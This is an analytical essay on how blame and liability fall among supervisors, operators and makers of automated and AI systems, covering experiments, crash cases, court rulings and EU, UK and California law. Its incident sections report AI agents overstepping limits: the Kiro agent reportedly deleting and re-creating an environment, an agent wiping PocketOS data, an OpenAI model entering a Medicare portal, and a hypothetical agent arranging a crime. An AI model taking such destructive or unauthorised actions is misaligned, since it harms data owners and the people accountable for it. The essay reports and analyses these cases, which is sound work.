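A supervisor is often the last person to touch a workflow before it fails, and the easiest to find afterwards. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argued that people in this position tend to take more than their share of the blame. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

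### The crash of Air France Flight 447

One of Elish's cases is the Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. A plane stalls when its wings lose lift because the nose is too high and the speed too low. Normally, the Airbus's computers override any pilot command that would cause a stall. On this flight, ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the computers switched to a mode without that protection and left the pilots in control. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled.

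Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the cockpit made this harder to work out. The control sticks didn't show either pilot what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The nose also rose so far that the computer rejected the readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

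French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's training and the feedback the aircraft gave them. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. A CNN report mentioned only further down that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish attributes part of this to regulation. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When the handover itself causes an accident, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can be judged to have failed.

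Elish's account of how blame narrows to one person is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the pilots got too much of it. She accepts that they at first had enough time and knowledge to recover. She also relies on a few famous accidents, which can't show how often operators take undeserved blame.

Elish offers the Therac-25 radiation machine as a counterexample, because the press blamed the computer for its overdoses. The public heard about them nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned. If Elish is right about why this case differed, operators are most at risk of being blamed when the news comes before the investigation, and when they could see that something was wrong but could do little about it.

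### When a person and a car both make a mistake

Elish claims both that people blame the operator more than the machine and that they blame her more than she deserves. Psychologists can test the first part fairly easily, and *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine et al., 2020) reports five studies that do. Participants read about a car with a main driver, who steered, and a second driver, who was supposed to step in after a mistake. Either could be a person or a machine. In the most relevant version, the main driver failed to avoid a pedestrian, the second driver failed to step in, and the pedestrian died. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100.

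| Study | Participants | How much higher they rated the person than the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Short description | 786 | 16.9 points |
| 2. Short description | 382 | 17.5 points |
| 3. Choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 389 | 3.6 points |
| 4. Realistic newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 points |
| 5. Realistic newspaper article, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

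Chance is unlikely to explain any of these differences, but the last is small, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.3 points on a 100-point scale. The fifth study repeated the fourth with a different sample, so the change in participants probably explains most of the drop between them. The fifth is also the best guide to what the American public thinks.

In the first study, participants gave a machine 68 points when the other driver was also a machine. When the other driver was a person, they gave the machine only 57 as the main driver and 53 as the second driver, although it had done the same thing. This fits Elish's image closely, because the person's presence shielded the machine. It is less clear that the person was worse off, since Awad and Levine attribute the gap to lower ratings for the machine.

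Participants also took into account which driver had made the mistake. When the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian, they blamed the second driver far more, whether that driver was a person or a machine. In the first study, the gap in blame between the driver who had made the mistake and the one who hadn't was 64 points.

### Who chose the harmful act

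The two drivers in those stories made much the same mistake. An AI agent and its user usually do different things, and *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* shows that blame depends heavily on what each did. About 160 people read one of three versions of a story in which an AI hacked bank accounts. When the user had asked it only to make money and the AI chose the method, participants rated the AI's blame at 74 out of 100 on average and the user's at 50. When the user had ordered the hacking, the averages were 47 for the AI and 87 for the user. The standardised gap was moderate in the first case (0.48) and large in the second (0.96). The ratings hardly changed if the AI had chosen the goal as well as the method.

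People still judged a human more harshly than an AI for the same act. When *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* reversed the roles, they gave 94 points for blame to a person who chose the hacking, 20 more than they gave the AI for the same choice.

A further experiment added a developer who had skipped the safety tests that could have revealed the problem. Participants then rated the user lower, even though the user had also left the AI unsupervised in the new story. Their ratings of the AI stayed about the same. This suggests that telling people early what those further from the accident did can protect a supervisor from undeserved blame.

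Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, studied cases in which nobody knows who made the mistake. In four experiments with 302, 602, 296 and 601 people, participants read that a team at a bank, made up of either two people or a person and an AI, had mishandled loan applications. They then used a slider to divide responsibility between the two members. In every experiment, they gave a person more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, with standardised differences from 0.24 to 0.71. This happened whether participants imagined themselves in the job or judged somebody else.

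People took more responsibility when working with an AI than with a colleague, but not always more than they assigned to the AI. In the first experiment, those who imagined working with an AI took 48 out of 100 points of responsibility, while those who imagined working with a colleague took 41. Answers about the AI also varied more. In the second experiment, when the harm was serious, the spread was about twice as wide for human-AI teams as for all-human ones, perhaps because people disagree about whether an AI can be responsible at all.

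Nyilasy and colleagues think autonomy explains the effect, because people see the AI as carrying out its instructions and the person as free to question them. In the second experiment, differences in perceived autonomy accounted for about 44% of the effect. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted their view of the AI to fit that judgement. The researchers did not preregister the experiments, a step that would have committed them to an analysis in advance.

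### Why the results differ

The order of events explains little. Across Awad and Levine's five studies, the effect of being the second driver ranged from lowering a driver's rating by 7 points to raising it by 2. In the hacking stories, a user who ordered the crime got more blame than the AI, although the AI acted last. This counts against the idea that blame simply falls on whoever is closest to the harm.

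Who chose the harmful act matters more. If one party clearly chose it, people mostly blame that party, human or not. If both failed in the same way, or nobody knows which of them failed, people lean towards blaming the human, though how much depends on the story and the participants. This would reconcile most of the experiments described here, but not all the earlier research. The hacking paper cites two studies of automated vehicles in which people blamed humans less than the systems. Those studies and Awad and Levine's were all about cars, so the kind of task alone can't explain the disagreement.

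None of these experiments involved a supervisor who approved a bad step. The results suggest that people would blame such a supervisor more than someone who only watched, because clicking "approve" looks like a choice. But the hospital's night clerk couldn't open the records behind the prompts, so approving was hardly a choice.

The experiments also do not establish how much blame anyone deserves, and the second part of Elish's claim depends on that. Nyilasy and colleagues describe participants as having no good reason to favour one team member over the other. But a bank may well expect its employee to check the AI's work, and someone who assumes this has a reason to hold the employee more responsible.

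### How responsible supervisors feel

Supervisors also judge themselves, and the design of their screens can affect how they do so. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, participants saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one. An AI aid left all six available for some participants and only four, two or one for others. The aid always left the right action available in the first nine emergencies, but every action in the tenth led to a crash.

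Afterwards, people who had been left with only one action felt much less responsible for the crash than people who had more options. The published test result implies that the number of options accounted for about 36% of the variation in participants' ranked answers, a large effect. But people with two options felt about as responsible as people with six.

The groups may also have had different experiences. People with one option could hardly make a mistake in the first nine emergencies, so most of them probably saw only the crash that nobody could prevent. The others made more mistakes and may have been thinking partly of drones they had crashed themselves.

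Even so, the lack of any difference between two options and six is worrying. A company could make its supervisors feel responsible by adding a second button that does nothing useful. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices", which make oversight look real without making it effective. Their participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because this couldn't save the drone. An approval prompt comes close to a pseudo-choice if the supervisor can't see what she is approving and her employer expects her to keep the queue moving.

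### Judging a supervisor's care in hindsight

Investigators judge a supervisor after they know what went wrong, so they may be prone to hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who learn how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was, and don't realise that the knowledge has changed their view.

A 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgments about whether to employ a supervisor. One group had to decide whether a city should pay someone to watch a drawbridge in winter, in case of a flood. Only 24% thought the risk justified it. Another group learned that the city had not hired anyone and that a flood had followed, and 57% judged the city negligent. Warning people about hindsight made little difference.

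Experts are affected too. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to review the care in real cases where patients had been injured. The researchers made a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. This may partly reflect outcome bias, a related error in which people judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time.

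Hindsight can make a supervisor's correct decision look reckless. In the earlier example of a $2 check and a $5,000 loss, the rule for intervention is that a reviewer who catches half of the harmful actions should check an action only if its chance of harm is above 1 in 1,250. If the real chance was 1 in 5,000, she was right to skip the check. An investigator who has just seen the loss may think the chance was more like 1 in 100, which would make skipping the check reckless.

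A fairer method is to hide the outcome. An employer could take 50 prompts from the night of the accident, including the bad one, and ask other clerks which they would refuse. If most of them also approved the bad merge, the night clerk was no more careless than her colleagues. The test is fair only if they have the same information and no more time than she had. Knowing they were being tested might also make them more careful than usual.

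### Amazon and the Kiro agent

In real disputes, the parties usually give their own versions before any independent investigator does. In December 2025 an interruption affected Cost Explorer, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the incident, blamed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had decided to delete and re-create the environment. Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

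Both sides accept that there was an interruption but disagree about how serious it was. Engadget's headline is *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon calls the interruption brief and says it affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers enquired about it.

The newspaper and Amazon disagree about the cause, but an investigator could accept both explanations. The newspaper's describes what the agent did, and Amazon's describes why it was able to do it.

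Amazon also argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. It is right that anyone with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but the chance of harm also depends on who or what holds them. If an agent is more likely than an engineer to deal with a problem by deleting everything and starting again, it is more dangerous to give the agent those permissions.

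Calling the failure "user error" makes it sound like one engineer's mistake, although Amazon employed the user, made the agent and ran the service. According to Engadget, its leaders had also set a target for 80% of employees to use Kiro every week, and tracked how many did. The engineers could have granted narrower permissions, and their managers could have required them to do so before encouraging everyone to use the tool.

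Amazon sells Kiro to customers, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that clears the agent. Blaming the user resembles a moral crumple zone, though a mild one, since Amazon named no engineer. Amazon was more candid about a separate incident on its shopping site, where it again blamed a user error but added that its own systems had let the error do more damage than they should have. That explanation is more useful because it identifies something the company can fix.

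### The nine-second deletion at PocketOS

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted data at the software company PocketOS in nine seconds. The company's founder, the person closest to the failure, blamed the agent, the design of the infrastructure provider's service, and overly broad permissions. The deletion isn't in doubt, but how much each of the three contributed is still unclear.

Nine seconds is too short for most supervisors to step in, so the people who could have prevented the loss had to act beforehand:

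| Complaint | Who could have acted | A safeguard that might have worked |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the data | The agent's maker | An approval prompt before any deletion |
| The provider's design | The provider | A delay before a deletion becomes permanent |
| Permissions that were too broad | Whoever granted them | Access that doesn't include the power to delete |

The founder's complaints can all be valid. If any one of these safeguards would have saved the data, the lack of each was a "but for" cause of the loss. The table leaves out PocketOS's own decisions. The company chose to use the agent, and could have limited the damage by keeping an up-to-date backup where the agent couldn't reach it. If PocketOS also granted the permissions, the third complaint applies partly to PocketOS.

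The nearest person isn't always the weakest. The founder, for example, could publish his version and direct attention to larger companies. A night clerk who approved a bad merge would probably have to rely on her employer to describe what happened, and her employer would have reasons to leave out how many prompts it had given her.

### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, the company responsible for the agent accepted most of the criticism. On 18 June 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model, the model accessed non-public statistics in a portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August while reviewing training incidents after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing a publicly available address.

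OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before it told anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports him saying that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, when they should have told ministers directly.

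OpenAI and the government agree on these dates and that the notice came too late. Other important points rest mainly on OpenAI's word, including that the breach was accidental and that the model reached no personal health records. The government's conduct may also come under scrutiny. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays and worries in Canberra.

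Different people could have prevented each of the two failures here. OpenAI could have stopped the model from reaching the portal, or noticed sooner that it had. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they misuse the internet, and that this had enabled the company to warn New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, could perhaps have protected it better, since Kwon called the breach "not super sophisticated". But its staff had little chance to intervene during the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

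Only OpenAI could have warned the agency sooner. An earlier warning would have let the agency look for the weakness weeks earlier, before somebody with worse intentions found it, though it would not have undone the breach.

Kwon also urged Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. This is sensible advice, but a weak website shouldn't excuse OpenAI, which was running the test and was best able to keep its model away from other people's systems.

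No operator became a moral crumple zone in the public account of this case. As with the Therac-25, the news came out months after the event, after the company had traced the failure to its own system. No outside supervisor had been watching the model either, so nobody else was close enough to blame. A senior executive answered for the company in public, though its head, Sam Altman, declined to attend. The government is still considering whether the breach broke Australian law.

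## How the law divides liability between supervisor, operator and maker

When a dispute about blame reaches court, the judge or jury must also decide who pays. After a failure in a supervised workflow, an injured person may be able to sue the supervisor, the operator (here, the organisation that uses the system) or the maker. The supervisor's mistake may be the easiest to prove, but a supervisor can seldom afford to pay for a serious injury.

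### Three kinds of claim

People are negligent if they fail to take reasonable care and so harm someone to whom they owed that care. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work.

| Claim | Usual defendant | What the claimant must prove | Difficulty with a supervised system |
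|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Supervisor, operator or maker | The defendant owed a duty of care, broke it and so caused the damage | Showing what a careful person would have noticed or done |
| Product liability | Maker | The product was defective, and the defect caused the damage | Showing that the supervisor's mistake wasn't the only cause |
| Vicarious liability | Supervisor's employer | The supervisor committed a wrong, such as negligence, in the course of her work | If she took reasonable care, her employer has no wrong to pay for |

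In the hospital case, the injured patient could argue that the night clerk was negligent and that the hospital is vicariously liable. But if the clerk had too many prompts to check, a court may find that she took reasonable care, and this claim would fail. The patient would do better to sue the hospital for its own negligence in organising the work. The hospital isn't vicariously liable for the agent as it would be for a nurse, because software is not an employee.

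In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a test for reasonable care. A person is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the chance of harm without it, and L the loss. This is close to the rule for intervention, except that Hand's formula assumes the precaution works. By this test, the earlier example's reviewer who catches 5% of harmful actions isn't careless to skip a $2 check that would prevent only $1 of expected loss. Her company is careless if it doesn't remove the agent's permission, which would prevent a $20 expected loss at a cost of $5. Courts seldom calculate care this precisely, but a claimant can use the same reasoning against a company that relied on a check it knew to be poor.

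### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had installed its own driving software in a Volvo, so it was both maker and operator. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel as the backup driver.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

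| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could now be expected to see her |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent but holds back the brakes for a second |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer away |

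The software repeatedly reclassified Herzberg, each time treating her as a new object without using her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and backup drivers had sometimes seen people cross that way.

Uber had added the one-second delay so that the car wouldn't brake hard for false alarms and the driver could take over. The software was designed not to brake hard if that could only soften a crash rather than prevent it. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggest that these systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

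Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. Two seconds is less than the average takeover time in driving studies, so an attentive driver might only have reduced the impact. But Vasquez was supposed to keep her hands and foot close to the controls, which should have made her quicker.

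Uber had made Vasquez's job harder. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing its drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. It had no safety division, and the head of operations served as safety manager without experience in safety management. The NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", a risk for which Uber had no effective countermeasures.

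The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The NTSB does not rule on fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

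Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, and in 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. ABC15 reports that the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

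Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, since she could have put the phone away. But prosecuting her did nothing about the one-person crews or unwatched recordings. Uber addressed those itself when it resumed testing, by putting a second person back in each car and adding cameras that alert the crew when the driver looks away for several seconds.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The first jury to hold Tesla liable for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, also found the driver mostly responsible. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend,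 Dillon Angulo.

Tesla (2025), in a motion after the trial, summarised the three design defects that the plaintiffs alleged:

- Autopilot worked on a road where Tesla should have blocked its use.
- It checked the driver's attention through his hands on the wheel, not with a camera.
- Its automatic braking responded only to obstacles in the car's lane.

They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Florida has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a reasonably foreseeable use. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and not using that design made the product unreasonably dangerous.

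Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he wouldn't have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla also said that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

McGee's admission doesn't clear Tesla, because a crash can have more than one "but for" cause. If a better design would have kept his eyes on the road, Tesla's design was a cause too. If Tesla is right about other cars of the time, the braking claim looks weaker than the monitoring claim. But the monitoring claim has a weakness too, because a camera alert might not have stopped McGee from reaching for a phone he had just dropped.

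Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that the jury in Benavides put 67% of the responsibility on the driver, McGee, and 33% on Tesla. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. An earlier Marquette Law School article points out that Benavides was the first such case with a victim outside the car. That probably helped the plaintiffs, because bystanders have not chosen to rely on Autopilot.

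The jury valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo (law firm Hanson Bridgett, 2025). Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla owed $19.5 million and $23.1 million of those amounts, plus $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs (Autoblog, *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*).

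Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026), the plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence to find that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash. The appeal was still open in November, when Tesla was urging the court to set the verdict aside, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026).

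The court could also uphold the finding of liability but reduce the punitive damages. Tesla argues that they should be zero, or at most equal to the compensatory damages it owes. It also argues that Florida law caps them at three times that amount. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia support this cap if the court upholds liability. If the compensatory damages stay the same, these are the possible totals:

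| Punitive damages | Tesla pays in total |
|---|---|
| $200 million, as awarded | $243 million |
| Three times its compensatory damages | $170 million |
| Equal to its compensatory damages | $85 million |
| None | $43 million |

The couple's losses came to $129 million. If the court allows no punitive damages, Tesla will pay a third of that, and sharing the fault with the driver will have saved it $86 million. If the full award or the three-times cap stands, Tesla will pay more than the couple's entire losses. The ruling on punitive damages could therefore affect makers' incentives as much as the division of fault does.

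Business groups argue that such verdicts discourage safety features. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that braking for objects outside the lane could make a car stop for phantom threats and be hit from behind. It also warns that makers may leave out driver assistance if including one feature makes them liable for omitting others. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives makers a reason to build safer products, according to Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026).

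Neither side is neutral, and a verdict's effect on makers probably depends on the feature at issue. A verdict based on poor driver monitoring gives makers a reason to add monitoring, which costs much less than giving up Autopilot. Makers would find it harder to plan for a verdict that faulted them for lacking technology nobody sold in 2019.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 tries to regulate supervision before harm occurs. It sets duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and AI in products such as medical devices. Many coding and office agents fall outside this category. The Act calls the maker the "provider" and the operator the "deployer".

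Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the supervisor to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
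- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and, if it appears to present a risk, suspend its use and alert the provider. It must keep the system's automatic logs that are under its control for at least six months. Breaches of these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Neither article imposes a duty on the supervisor as an employee.

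These rules overlap heavily with Passi and Singh's four conditions, and as written they rule out the hospital's arrangement. But awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since training people about it did not reduce their errors of omission in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier also argue that the Act's focus on the provider neglects causes in the workplace, and ask whether the law should regulate the risk itself instead of awareness of it. A hospital could satisfy a literal reading of the rules by adding a warning to the screen without changing the number of prompts.

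The Act also fits AI agents poorly. Baum and colleagues point out that the models of oversight behind such rules come from systems with identifiable points where a person can step in. They think setting an agent's terms in advance arguably counts as oversight under Article 14. That may be right, but the supervisor would still need a way to interrupt the agent.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

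### Can a law make people supervise well?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argued that the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies expect of them. The policies therefore do harm, in his view, because they make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff.

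Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list reasons to involve a person besides catching errors, such as giving reasons for a decision, treating people with dignity, or slowing a process down. They argue that lawmakers should specify the person's role and give her what she needs to perform it. A caseworker who misses most of an algorithm's mistakes may still be useful to a claimant who wants someone to hear her objection. But that doesn't make up for the missed mistakes if lawmakers required a caseworker in order to catch them.

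In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Laux accepts that supervisors are fallible and proposes building institutions around that fact, as democracies do with officials, for example by requiring justifications and making some decisions collective. His proposal differs from Green's, but both want someone to check the oversight.

Anthropic's test with dangerous commands supports Green's first step, although it involved software testers rather than officials. His second step is harder to prove because it requires knowing which algorithms agencies would have adopted without the promise of human review. The AI Act partly addresses his argument by requiring that supervisors have competence, authority and support. But Articles 14 and 26 don't expressly require anyone to measure how many faults a supervisor catches. An employer could measure this by planting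 faults.

### Product liability in the EU

The AI Act gives an injured person no right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. The main new route to compensation is the revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

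A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive helps in several ways:

1. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the maker fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. The same applies if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
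3. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused it.
4. If the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

The maker can rebut each presumption. If an oversight screen violates Article 14, that may well count as a breach of a mandatory safety rule. But the directive begins to apply about a year before Article 14 does, so early claimants may not be able to use this argument.

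The six-month minimum for keeping logs could also leave claimants without evidence. A claimant normally has three years to sue after she learns of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. By the time she sues, a deployer may have lawfully deleted the record of what the supervisor approved. A maker can't disclose evidence it doesn't have, and a hospital that only uses an agent is not normally a defendant under the directive.

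The directive's most important rule for supervised systems is that a maker can't reduce its liability to the victim by showing that a third party also contributed to the harm. If a court found that Autopilot was defective in a case like Benavides, the maker would owe the bystanders all their compensation, not 33% of it, and could then try to recover some from the driver under national law. If the driver himself were injured, the court could reduce his compensation because of his own fault.

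### Autonomy as a defence in California

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

Amazon's explanation of the Kiro interruption illustrates this. If a similar case reached a California court, a company couldn't escape liability by arguing that its agent had decided by itself to delete the environment, but it could still argue that the supervising engineer had granted the wrong permissions.

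### A British shield for the person in charge

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the "user-in-charge" of a self-driving car, the person in the car who is able to take control. While an authorised feature is driving, she generally commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, and the company behind the feature is answerable to regulators for it. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance and roadworthiness. If the car signals her to take over, she must do so within a set period, after which the protection ends. Under a 2018 act, the car's insurer compensates victims and may then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

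This protection would have covered neither Vasquez nor McGee. The Act doesn't count a car as driving itself if a person has to monitor it and be ready to step in immediately. That rule is sensible given how badly people do that job, but it gives makers a reason to sell their systems as driver assistance, which leaves the driver legally responsible for much the same journey. The Act limits this by prohibiting marketing that could mislead people into thinking a car drives itself when it doesn't. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full regime into force in the second half of 2027.

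### Courts and AI agents

A ruling on a simpler system suggests how courts may treat AI agents. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a bereavement fare. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

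In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a job applicant sued the maker of software that employers used to screen candidates. A federal judge in California let his discrimination claim proceed on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated rejecting candidates to its software. One rejection had arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. The judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated, but if the theory succeeds, a maker could be liable even when its customers formally make the decisions.

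Neither case involved a supervisor who approved a bad step, so they don't settle how a court would divide responsibility between her, her employer and the maker.

Criminal law is harder to apply, because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines a user who gives an agent a lawful goal. The agent goes beyond its instructions and pays people through a labour-hire website to carry out parts of a crime. None of them knows the whole plan, the user didn't intend it, and the agent is not a legal person. Krook proposes making users and hired workers strictly liable (liable without proof of intent) for risks that are common knowledge, and developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks.

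The gap is real but narrower than Krook suggests. A user who knows that an agent tends to break the law and runs it anyway may already be reckless, which is enough for some offences. Strict liability for users would also put the risk back on the person closest to the agent, who may have had no way to see what it was doing. Strict liability would be easier to justify for a company that can limit what the agent can buy.

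### Who gains from a supervisor in name only

A company may appoint a supervisor because she makes the workflow safer or because she gives it somebody to blame. The second reason is stronger under some rules than others:

| Rule | Who bears the risk | Effect of a supervisor in name only |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with each party paying its share | Everyone at fault, including the supervisor | May reduce what the maker pays |
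| Vicarious liability | The supervisor's employer | Employer pays for her carelessness |
| EU AI Act | Provider and deployer, through fines | Breaks the rules if she lacks competence, authority or support |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Maker | Doesn't reduce what an injured bystander can claim |
| California's AB 316 | Whoever is liable under other law | Company can still blame her |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Company behind the self-driving feature, and the insurer | Car doesn't qualify as self-driving if she has to monitor it |

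A maker gains most from blaming the supervisor when each party pays only its share of the damages and the supervisor is not its employee. Tesla's drivers, for example, are customers, so Tesla does not directly pay for their mistakes. An employer gains less because it usually has to pay for its own supervisor's negligence. It may still prefer to blame her to protect its reputation or to avoid a finding that it organised the work badly.

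The EU directive removes much of the maker's incentive to shift liability to customers, but only for certain losses. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data that people don't use solely for work. Companies can't claim under it, so a business like PocketOS that loses its customer records has to rely mainly on its contracts. A maker can write terms that require customers to review everything the agent does, and cap its own liability if they don't. An approval prompt gives the maker a record that the customer agreed to the action, even if the person who clicked "yes" had no practical way to judge it.
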